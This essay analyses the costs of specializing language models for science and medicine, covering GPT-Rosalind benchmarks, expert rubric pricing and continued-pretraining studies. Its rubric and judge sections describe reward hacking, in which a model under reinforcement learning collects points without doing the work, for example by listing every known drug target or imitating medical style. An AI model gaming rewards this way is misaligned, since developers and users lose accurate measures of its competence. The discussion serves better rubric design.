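GPT-Rosalind is a tougher test of the sceptics' view because OpenAI, a leading laboratory, built it with recent methods. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI released it in April 2026 to vetted American organizations and later extended access to organizations in other countries.

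GPT-Rosalind's launch results were mixed. It beat the general GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public research benchmark. In a separate test on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of its ten attempts at a prediction task ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. But OpenAI gives no general model's score for that task, so we can't tell how much specialization contributed.

OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the new version combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a general model, with greater ability in fields such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% against GPT-5.5's 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% against 55.8% on laboratory protocols. The genomics gap would amount to one or two questions on a test the size of GeneBench-Pro,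 the genomics test's 129-question successor. The largest gain, on laboratory protocols, came on a test built from private data, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

Besides improving accuracy, GPT-Rosalind used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on the genomics test and 5 to 7% fewer on the other two. Customers might pay for that saving even if the two models scored the same.

The lead is wider on LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks written by practising scientists. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the available points, so a modest difference in points can produce a larger difference in pass rates when many answers score near 70%. The gap in average scores was smaller, with GPT-Rosalind earning 57.6% of the points and GPT-5.5 earning 51.9%.

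The lead was also uneven across types of work. Liu and colleagues found the largest gains, about 8 points each, in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticizing results. The gain was 0.1 points on items that required the model to generate an exact construct. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 44.8% on handling uncertainty and caveats, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5. This pattern looks more like the result of teaching the model what scientists value in an answer than of adding many new facts, though scores alone can't prove it.

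GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench may overstate the difference in their capabilities. OpenAI co-developed the benchmark and uses it to guide its work on GPT-Rosalind, so the model may be better adapted to this test than to scientific work in general. Safeguards may also have blocked some of GPT-5.5's answers on biology, which would account for part of the gap.

GPT-Rosalind's scores show that a leading laboratory can still improve on a strong general model. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-Rosalind cost to train, so a downstream actor can't use the scores to estimate what such an improvement would cost.

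### Later general models

GPT-Rosalind's June lead didn't last long. OpenAI began releasing a new general model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for that model and an earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of the tests OpenAI had used for GPT-Rosalind.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
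|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench, average points | 51.9% | 57.6% | 59.9% (probably) | 60.3% (probably) |
| LifeSciBench, tasks passed | 25.7% | 36.1% | – | – |

The announcement does not make clear whether the newer LifeSciBench scores are average points or pass rates. Average points are more likely, because otherwise the pass rate would have more than doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both newer general models score higher than the June version of GPT-Rosalind, slightly if the figures are average points and by a wide margin if they are pass rates. OpenAI may also have revised the tests in the meantime, and it reports each newer model's best score at any effort setting, so small differences mean little.

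The medicinal chemistry result is harder to dismiss. If the test stayed roughly the same, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by 22.3 points, about nine times the 2.4-point gap between GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5. On LifeSciBench, the general model improved by 8.0 points and the specialist by 5.7. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol on June 30, the same month as the GPT-Rosalind update, so the specialist's lead over OpenAI's best general model may have lasted only weeks.

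General models are also taking on work that once seemed to need a specialized system. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests on five targets found evidence that the designs bound to them.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced a new version on October 30, after OpenAI had published the scores in the table, so those scores do not show that general models lead the latest specialist. OpenAI evidently still thinks specialization is worth paying for. But it has released three versions in about six months, which suggests that a developer who wants to stay ahead of general models has to keep paying.

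### Waiting instead of paying

If a specialized model's lead is temporary, the money spent on it mostly gets its developers a better model sooner. Jeong and colleagues point out that the general Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outscored Meditron's 70-billion-parameter medical Llama on a public leaderboard of medical question tests. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, about five months after Meditron appeared. By that measure, Meditron's compute and labour gave it a lead of about five months. Anyone who had waited would have got a higher-scoring model for free, and it would have been much smaller and cheaper to run.

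Whether to wait therefore depends on what those months are worth. A hospital with patients to treat or a company with competitors may reasonably pay for them, but someone without a deadline has little reason to. For that person, the published cost of a specialized model may be much higher than the price of getting the same capability later. High training costs may therefore not keep a capability out of reach, because the price can fall to almost nothing while the person waits.

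Waiting also has risks. Those who wait can't control what the next model is good at or whether its developer will release the weights. Progress can also be slower than expected. On GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly six times as many problems as the earlier GPT-5.2, and in June 2026 OpenAI thought models might master the test by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1%.

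A downstream actor must also wait for an open-weight model, which will trail the best closed ones. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it, so it depends on the test. In biology, the wait may be longer than progress in software suggests. OpenAI found that its own models led open models such as GLM 5.2 by significantly more on GeneBench-Pro than coding tests would predict, and it concludes that open models are more specialized for coding. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and it used its own models to refine the questions, although it expected this to make the test harder for them.

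OpenAI reports the gap as a difference in scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly open models are improving on the same problems. The length of the wait is therefore the weakest part of the sceptics' case. An estimate based on coding or general tests would probably be too short for someone who needs a model that is good at genomics.

People who need answers rather than their own model can pay to use a closed one. OpenAI says running a model on a GeneBench-Pro problem costs several dollars. But this works only for customers the developer is willing to serve. OpenAI vets organizations before giving them access to GPT-Rosalind, and it left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its biology comparisons because they refused most of the questions. Developers can't restrict an open-weight model in these ways once someone has downloaded it, so the risk of misuse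 depends more on how far open models lag behind closed ones than on what the best closed model can do.

A team can also specialize the best open-weight model available now and repeat the work when a better one appears. It loses the compute it spent on the old model, but it can reuse the domain text, the training tasks and the tests. Repeating the work can be cheap, as Meditron's recent successor shows. A team that expects general models to keep improving should therefore spend as little as it can on long training runs and put more of its budget into materials it can reuse with the next base model.

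## The case that expert judgement is the main cost

Reusable tasks and tests are only a good investment if they are accurate, and in most professions only a qualified person can judge that. Software is an exception, because a program can run a model's code to test whether it works. Treatment plans and experimental designs have no such automatic check. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

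People who think expert judgement is the main cost of specialization point out that anyone can rent chips and copy published text. A model can't learn expert work until someone qualified has decided what a good answer is, and its developer needs the same judgement again to check whether the training worked. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train and test models, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it". Because some supporters of this view, like Foody, make their living from selling expertise, prices and headcounts are better evidence than their arguments.

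### What the training text would cost to write

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) give the broadest estimate of the human labour behind language models. They studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and concluded that paying people to write the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

Their method is to estimate replacement cost, meaning what it would take to recreate an equally useful dataset from scratch. Most developers disclose how much text they used but not what was in it, so Kandpal and Raffel ignored quality and counted words. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

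Cost of writing = words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. A 5,000-word academic paper would take 2.8 hours and cost $11. The other side of the comparison uses existing estimates of each model's hardware and energy costs and, for a few models, staff salaries.

They deliberately chose low figures, so that more realistic ones would only strengthen their conclusion. The formula gives a cost of $85,560 for the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, almost 400 times as much.

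The ratio of writing cost to training cost is about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, and the second figure is far outside the range in Kandpal and Raffel's summary. The cost of writing depends only on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the number of parameters and the price of chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token, so it was cheap to train for the amount of text used. A high ratio can therefore result from cheap compute, even if the text was ordinary.

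The same method gives an estimate of what Meditron's corpus would cost to write. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, its 48.1 billion tokens are about 36 billion words. Writing them would cost $77 million, about 1,800 times what the larger model's training compute would cost today. At *Britannica*'s actual cost per word, it would cost $29 billion. The Meditron team paid neither amount, because researchers had already written the papers and copying them costs almost nothing.

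Replacement cost, then, is an estimate of value that nobody has actually paid. Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue that developers owe writers compensation. They also present the opposing view, that an engineer who earns a promotion after reading a helpful blog post doesn't owe its author a share of the raise. That dispute doesn't affect a downstream actor's budget, which only has to cover what they can't get for free. Kandpal and Raffel also cite research in which models trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality, which suggests that someone who did have to pay for every word could buy about a quarter as much text.

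Replacement cost becomes an actual expense when the material doesn't exist yet. Medical papers are plentiful, but few people have written point-by-point schemes for marking a trainee's answer to a difficult case. A developer who wants thousands of these schemes usually has to pay qualified people to write them, and they charge far more than $3.85 an hour.

### What experts charge

Around the start of 2026, most reinforcement learning tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though Barber and Denain also heard of a few especially complex software tasks that cost $20,000. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at one of the newer laboratories had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Some tasks need simulated software, which costs extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to around $300,000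 for a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack.

Hourly rates give a second way to estimate the price of a task. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from the job boards of companies that hire people to train models. On December 4, 2026, the median for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. Rates for medicine and nursing differed widely between companies, with a median of $180 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Some of that difference probably comes from each company's mix of doctors and nurses and the countries where it recruits. Advertised rates may also be higher than what people end up earning.

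Narrow specialists can charge more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $400 for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports even higher top rates, but so few people can earn them that they are a poor basis for a budget.

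The buyer also pays the company that recruits and supervises the experts. Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. An hour for which a scientist earns $90 would therefore cost the client about $135, so $200 to $2,000 would pay for roughly 1.5 to 15 hours. This fits 凤凰网's description of a Mercor project in which contractors spent several hours on each task. They wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, then passed everything on for review.

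The market is growing fast. 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and that by June it was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about two thirds of its June revenue rate. That averages about $130 per person per day, so most of them must work part time or for much less than the advertised rates. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion before it pays its contractors.

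This spending is decent evidence that expert work is useful, because the buyers could have spent the money on chips instead. But about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build AI models. Those buyers are trying to improve models that are already among the best, and a small gain in such a model can be worth a great deal. Someone who only wants to make an open-weight model competent in one field may not need expert work of the same quality.

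Managing experts is also harder than finding them. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Another interviewee worried about contractors using language models to do work they are paid to do themselves. A laboratory can hire reviewers to catch this, but a downstream actor who doesn't know the field may not notice that the answers are wrong. Supervision by a company like Mercor may therefore be worth more to a small buyer than to a large one.

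### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Much of this money pays for rubrics. The scientist or doctor who writes one breaks a good answer into separate statements that a grader can mark as present or absent, and gives each statement a number of points. In the simplest version:

Score = points earned ÷ points available

Liu and colleagues publish an example from LifeSciBench, the life sciences benchmark on which OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind. The model receives data on gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour and has to sort the locations into four groups, name the main type of cell in each, and recommend one or two targeted treatments. The published part of the rubric totals 76 points. The table shows how many of those points an imaginary answer would earn if it analysed the tissue correctly but was weaker on treatment.

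| What the rubric rewards | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the tissue in each group, and the absence of an immune group | 30 | 30 |
| Naming five possible drug targets | 15 | 15 |
| Giving the correct figures for one of the targets | 6 | 0 |
| Recommending two of the targets and a matching drug for each | 22 | 11 |
| Warning that another type of treatment may work poorly | 3 | 0 |
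| Total | 76 | 56 |

The answer scores 74%, above the 70% pass mark. If it had wrongly reported a group of immune cells, it would have lost 10 points, scored 61% and failed. The buyer pays for an expert to set these weights, and this expert decided that the one observation was worth 10 points and the correct figures for a drug target were worth 6 altogether. Another oncologist might have chosen different weights, and the same answer might then have failed.

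HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is similar but uses penalties more. Its physicians assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Harmful or misleading statements lose points, so one dangerous sentence can cancel the gains from several good ones. The total is divided by the sum of the positive points available. In both benchmarks, a grader checks the criteria one at a time. The grader is usually a language model, because paying a doctor to read every answer would be far too expensive.

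Developers can use the same score as the reward in reinforcement learning, but the rubric then needs to be more robust than one used only for testing. A model that makes many thousands of attempts will find any way to collect points without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in a task, and one founder said it took many rounds of revision to achieve. For example, nothing in the published part of the cancer rubric deducts points for naming too many drug targets, so a model trained on it could learn to list every target it knows. That would matter little in a one-off test, but a training rubric would need another criterion to prevent it, written by someone who knows the field.

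### Two benchmarks as measures of labour

OpenAI hasn't said what either benchmark cost, but the number of people involved gives some idea of the scale.

| | LifeSciBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 750 research tasks | 5,000 conversations |
| Experts who wrote the material | 173 scientists | 262 physicians |
| Rubric criteria | 19,020 | 48,562 |
| Criteria per item | 25 | 10 |
| Items per expert | 4 | 19 |
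| Criteria per expert | 110 | 185 |

LifeSciBench needed more work per item than HealthBench. Its writers all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote the questions and rubrics and supplied 1,062 supporting files, such as microscope images, spreadsheets and instrument readings. HealthBench is broader but has fewer criteria per conversation, and OpenAI used language models to produce many of the conversations, which left the physicians more time to decide what a good reply should contain.

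The LifeSciBench tasks took work to review as well as to write. Liu and colleagues report that each accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six rounds of automated checks. Reviewers looked for factual errors and for rubrics that rewarded something the question didn't require. Each task also needed either an answer that reviewers could verify or agreement from at least 90% of the experts in its field. Requiring agreement is expensive because experts who disagree have to discuss the judgement or drop the task.

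OpenAI then brought in another 453 experts, none of whom had written any of the tasks, to rate the finished benchmark. This was more than two and a half validators for every writer. They had an average of 12 years' experience, and 97% had a doctorate. Over 96% of their ratings were favourable on each of four questions, including whether the task was realistic and whether it tested the right skills. This suggests the benchmark is generally sound, but agreeing that a task looks sound is much easier than solving it independently and getting the same answer, so a subtle mistake in a rubric could survive this kind of review.

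A downstream actor doesn't need anything this elaborate to train a model. OpenAI had good reason to be thorough because it expected other scientists to examine its benchmark. But a developer who skips expert review gives up the main reason to trust the result. The benchmark has 750 tasks, including 171 that no model passed. Without expert review, a developer couldn't tell whether such tasks were too difficult or wrong.

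### A worked example

The task prices and the size of LifeSciBench together give a rough idea of what a specialist dataset might cost:

750 tasks × $200 = $150,000

750 tasks × $2,000 = $1.5 million

This estimate is an analogy, because the prices are mainly for software and office tasks, not research problems. It also leaves out the 453 validators, who would add about $300,000 if each worked five hours at a cost to the client of $135 an hour.

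Judging by hourly rates, the analogy seems roughly right. Suppose writing, revising and reviewing a task takes ten hours. At $135 an hour, each task would cost $1,350, and 750 tasks would cost about $1 million. Ten hours is a guess, but the total would stay within the range above if each task took between about 1.5 and 15 hours.

By comparison, the compute for Meditron-70B would cost about $42,000 today, and the compute for Me-LLaMA-70B about $112,000. Even the low estimate for 750 tasks is higher than either figure, and the high estimate is 36 times the cost of compute for Meditron-70B and 13 times that for Me-LLaMA-70B. Sixteen physicians wrote questions for Meditron and graded its answers. At $180 an hour each, they would together have earned $42,000 in less than two working days.

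A smaller set of tasks would be cheaper but less precise. If a model passes about half the tasks on a test, chance alone can move its score by roughly 14 points in either direction on a 50-task test, and by about 3.6 points on a 750-task test. The 50 tasks would cost $10,000 to $100,000 and would be enough to show that a model had gone from failing to competent, but not to detect the gains of 2 or 3 points that the medical projects reported. Comparing two models on the same questions narrows the margin of error somewhat. A developer who also wants to train on expert tasks needs a second set, because a model's score on tasks it has trained on is a poor measure of how it will do on new ones.

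Once someone has released expert work, it can be as cheap to use as published text. OpenAI made HealthBench public, so anyone can test a medical model against the judgement of 262 physicians for the price of running the test. This weakens the case that expert judgement has to be the main cost in medicine, where laboratories and universities have published many tests. LifeSciBench is less open. Liu and colleagues say licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit what OpenAI releases, and that OpenAI excluded or restricted some content that could be dangerous if widely shared. If experts in a field keep their tests private, each new developer has to pay for the work again.

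A developer who is an expert can do the work without paying wages, but it still takes time. At ten hours per task, 750 tasks would take one person almost four years of full-time work. Even 50 tasks would take about three months, and nobody else would have checked them.

### Why laboratories still spend more on compute

The companies with the most experience of training models spend far more on compute than on experts, which is the obvious objection to the claim that expert judgement is the main cost of building a capable model. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on the environments in which models practise tasks. Mercor and Handshake together were earning at a rate of about $3 billion a year from all their customers, less than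 a sixth of OpenAI's projected compute spending.

The objection is right about frontier models. A leading laboratory pays for pretraining and for the many experiments needed to decide how to do it. Its models are also very large, which makes every attempt at a task expensive. Someone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from the pretraining and experiments without paying for them, and can choose a smaller model. Expert work doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because a physician takes as long to write a rubric for a small model as for a large one.

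Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much a laboratory spends on compute for each task. They expected attempts to average 500,000 tokens soon, and assumed a model makes 64 attempts at each task. At $15 per million tokens, which was the price of using xAI's Grok 4, that comes to $480. If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that laboratories should be willing to pay thousands of dollars for a good task, since a poor one would waste compute worth more than the task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, but the reasoning is sound as long as compute is that expensive.

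Training on a task can be much cheaper for a downstream actor. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at a task, each about 3,700 tokens long, the average for the larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2*. Learning from them takes about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If generating the attempts takes 85% of the total time, roughly as it did in that project, one pass over the task takes a little under half an hour on an H100 and costs about $1.40. Five passes would cost $7, plus the cost of the model that grades the answers. If the task cost $200 to write, the writing would account for nearly all the spending.

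Longer attempts make compute much more expensive. With 500,000 tokens per attempt, the same calculation gives about $190 for one pass and $930 for five, well within the range of what the task itself might cost. Expert work is therefore most likely to be the main cost when the model answers questions or explains its reasoning. If the model has to work for hours with software and data, compute could cost about as much as expert labour.

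Foody of Mercor, which sells expert data, says that a company can take a capable open model and train it further with a fraction of the resources that a frontier laboratory needs. Mercor hopes to sell to such companies, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the published compute figures for medical models support it. According to 茄子, Mercor expects AI start-ups and large businesses to bring in more revenue than AI model companies by 2028. If that happens, there should be better evidence of what small developers spend on experts. Most published prices now come from the market that serves the laboratories.

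Cheap compute also weakens the reason for buying expensive tasks. Erdil and colleagues argue that a laboratory should pay for quality because bad tasks waste costly training. But a developer who spends $7 on compute for each task loses little on a bad one. They can afford to train on many mediocre tasks, discard the ones that don't help, and try again. At market prices, experts would probably be their largest cost, which gives them a strong incentive to find something cheaper. They would still need some tasks they trusted to tell which of the cheap ones had helped.

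## How much domain text adds knowledge and how much adds style

Trusted tests matter for domain text as well as for training tasks, because a model trained on medical writing may sound like a doctor before it knows much more medicine. Supporters of expensive domain training think continued pretraining teaches a field's content, while sceptics suspect it mostly teaches vocabulary and style. If the sceptics are right, someone could pay for billions of tokens and be impressed by a model that is barely more capable than before.

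Progress is usually measured by how well a model predicts text from the field, which doesn't separate knowledge from style. A model can get better at predicting a company's filing by learning the standard wording of a risk warning or by learning what the company sells. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings. Each run took less than ten hours on one H100, or about $29 at the late-November 2026 price. Most of the improvement in prediction came in the first 200 million tokens, and Ponnock thinks the training mainly refined terminology and phrasing. That is plausible, since companies repeat much of the same language every year, but better prediction alone doesn't establish it.

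### German medicine, measured two ways

The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026), which tracked both exam accuracy and the judged quality of written answers. The researchers trained each of eight Qwen models, four from Qwen2.5 and four from Qwen3, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on a single pass through 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They saved 18 checkpoints, or copies of the model at successive stages of training.

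Before testing a checkpoint, they merged it with its base model by blending the old and new parameters. Merging restores abilities that training on raw text erodes. On a school mathematics test, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 71% to 58% after medical training and recovered to 72% once merged. Merging serves much the same purpose as Me-LLaMA's replay of general text but needs almost no compute.

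Doll and colleagues measured knowledge with German versions of MedQA and of three medical subjects from a standard multiple-choice exam. They measured answer quality by having each checkpoint and its base model answer 216 medical prompts. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then picked the better answer to each prompt or marked a tie.

The judge's preference reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. A third measure, which needed no judge, compared how often each token appeared in a model's answers before and after training. It reached 90% of its total change after 1.9 billion tokens, so most of the change in the models' wording came at about the same point in training as most of the gain in the judge's preference.

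The difference in speed is probably real, but the study measures it imprecisely. Two of the exam curves were too flat or noisy to use, which left six models to compare. Preference settled before exam scores in five of them. If the two measures settled at the same speed, chance would produce a difference at least this consistent about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), just above the usual 5% threshold. The estimates for individual models are even less precise. The smallest Qwen3 model needed an estimated 6.3 billion tokens to reach 90% of its exam gain, but the 95% interval runs from 3.8 to 13.7 billion, and the upper end exceeds the size of the whole corpus.

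### The saturating curve

These token counts come from fitting each model's results to a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

gain = A(1 − e^(−t/T))

Here A is the gain that training would eventually produce, t is the number of tokens the model has trained on, and T sets how fast the gain approaches A. Each further T tokens closes 63% of the remaining gap. To reach 90% of A, e^(−t/T) has to fall to 0.1, which happens when t is about 2.3T. For preference, a median of 1.7 billion tokens therefore gives a T of about 0.74 billion, and for exam accuracy, 3.5 billion tokens gives a T of about 1.5 billion.

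Suppose a developer stops at 1.7 billion tokens. The model's style is nearly settled, at 90% of its eventual gain. Its share of the knowledge gain is:

1 − e^(−1.7/1.52) ≈ 0.67

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Tokens of domain text | Share of preference gain | Share of exam gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49% | 28% |
| 1 billion | 74% | 48% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% | 67% |
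| 3.5 billion | 99% | 90% |
| 9.5 billion | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The example combines medians across models, so it doesn't describe any particular one, but it shows that the lag between style and knowledge is fairly modest. By the time the example model's style has settled, it has about two thirds of the knowledge it will gain from this text.

The percentages also don't measure how large A is. If the full exam gain is six points, a developer who stops at 1.7 billion tokens gives up two of them. Doll and colleagues scheduled the learning rate for the whole corpus, so a checkpoint partway through a long run isn't quite the same as a finished short run. A run planned to end at 2 billion tokens might do somewhat better than the curve suggests.

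For a budget, the levelling off probably matters more than the lag. Nearly all the gain on the curve comes within the first 5 billion tokens, and Meditron's corpus was almost ten times that size. A 70-billion-parameter model may keep learning for longer, and research papers may contain more to learn than web pages, but small models seem to stop benefiting early.

### What the early gains consist of

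Doll and colleagues had the judge rate the same answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement to find out what drove the judge's preferences. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early. Factuality kept rising until the end of training, most visibly in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and closely followed the exam scores. The team concludes that most of the early gain in preference came from changes in surface style.

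That reading fits the data, but the judge's factuality scores are limited by its own medical knowledge, and no doctor checked the answers. The team chose GPT-5-mini because it agreed well with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, but both could share a bias toward confident medical prose.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, is a more demanding test. The team used 180 of its conversations, 151 of them machine-translated into German. Only two of the eight models scored higher after training than their base models did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from about 0.155 to 0.18 (out of 1), and the smallest Qwen3 rose from about 0.01 to no more than 0.05. These two models also had the clearest exam gains. The other three Qwen3 models scored lower after training than before.

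By contrast, the judge preferred the trained version of seven of the eight models, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the training almost always worked. By the physicians' criteria, the training seems to have produced a more useful model in two cases, and one of those models was still nearly useless. HealthBench may be somewhat unfair to these models because it also rewards caution and careful reasoning, which developers normally teach in post-training and this project didn't try to teach. Even so, it is the closest of the team's measures to what a patient or doctor would want.

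A developer who used such a judge in reinforcement learning would risk reward hacking, because the same weakness means a model could earn much of the reward by writing in a medical style. This is another reason to pay experts for rubrics that tie points to specific content.

### Small models and cheap gains

Preference gain per unit of compute fell steeply as the models got larger. Doll and colleagues took each trained model's win rate against its base model, subtracted 50%, and divided by the compute used. For Qwen2.5, the result fell from 63 percentage points per 10²⁰ FLOPs at 0.5 billion parameters to 5 at 7 billion. For Qwen3, it fell from 46 at 0.6 billion to 4 at 4 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate was slightly below 50%.

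Much of this follows from the compute formula, since all the models trained on the same text. The smallest Qwen2.5 model used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and gained roughly 13 points, while the largest used 4 × 10²⁰, about 20 times as many, and gained roughly 20. The calculation also counts the full 9.5 billion tokens for each model, although preference had mostly stopped changing after 2 billion.

The difference in dollars is small. The smallest Qwen2.5 run took 29 H100-hours and the largest took 251, which would cost about $86 and $740 at $2.95 an hour. Few buyers would accept a much weaker model to save $650. The fall in efficiency would matter more for a 70-billion-parameter model, but training one on 9.5 billion tokens would still cost only about $8,000.

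### How much of the gain is German

A model trained on German medical text learns German as well as medicine, and an earlier study by the same group gives a way to separate the two. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) built the medical corpus and used it to train Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion. To build the corpus, the team had a language model label about 260,000 web pages as medical or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier sorted 428 million German pages in about 400 A100-hours, which would cost $600 at $1.50 an hour.

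As a control, the team trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of it medical. The table shows average accuracy on four German medical exams.

| Further training | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | – |
| Random German web text | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| German medical text | 64.9% | 65.3% |

Random German text produced 2.6 of the 5.8 points gained before merging and 3.9 of the 6.2 gained after it. On MedQA alone, the random text did slightly better than the medical text. So roughly half of the apparent medical learning came from practice in German or from general good-quality text, and the medical content added another 2 to 3 points. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the contribution of the medical content is uncertain.

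The results for the largest model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, complicate the idea that models learn style more easily than knowledge. Its exam average rose from 71.9% to 74.9%, half the gain of the smaller models, which suggests it gained some knowledge. But its answers apparently got worse, because the judge preferred the original model to the trained version. Doll and colleagues suspect that the way they merged the models, or settings they hadn't tuned for that size, caused this.

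At 7 billion parameters, judged quality improved much more than exam scores did. The trained Qwen2.5 model won 31% of its comparisons with the untrained 24-billion-parameter model, up from 9% before training. A separate review by GPT-4.1 found that the trained 7-billion-parameter models' answers contained fewer invented or overconfident claims but were wordier. Exam scores were a poor guide to whether output was usable. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved by almost 7 points on the exams, but after training it mixed languages in 207 of its 216 written answers, up from 12.

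### Law, medicine and accounting in Portuguese

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) report results more favorable to domain training in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*. They expected specialization to matter less in larger models, which have room to learn a field along with everything else. To test this, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and filtered a Portuguese web collection into sets of legal, medical and accounting text, each with 8.4 billion tokens. They trained some copies of each model on seven passes through one of these sets, and others on one pass through the whole unfiltered collection of about 58 billion tokens, so that both used the same compute.

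The tests were Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, including the bar exam and the exam for doctors who trained abroad. The team scored each question by perplexity, which here is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the correct letter. A probability of 50% gives a score of 2 and 25% gives a score of 4, so lower scores are better. Perplexity can show small improvements that accuracy would miss, but it doesn't show how many more questions the model would get right.

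The specialized models beat the general ones in all three fields and at every size. In law, their efficiency advantage grew with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the general model needed 1.6 times as much compute as the specialized one to reach its best score. At 14 billion, it needed 4.3 times as much, and its best score was still worse. The 14-billion-parameter legal model scored best after training on 12.6 billion tokens, which would cost about $2,200 on H100s.

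Malaquias Junior and colleagues also considered whether their filter had simply picked better-written pages, which should have helped the specialized models on other subjects too. But the general models did better on Portuguese exams that left out law, medicine and accounting, so the legal text seems to have taught something specific to law. This is some of the clearest evidence that domain text adds knowledge as well as style. The medical and accounting results are weaker because the collection had so little suitable text that the team had to accept pages its classifier rated as only slightly relevant.

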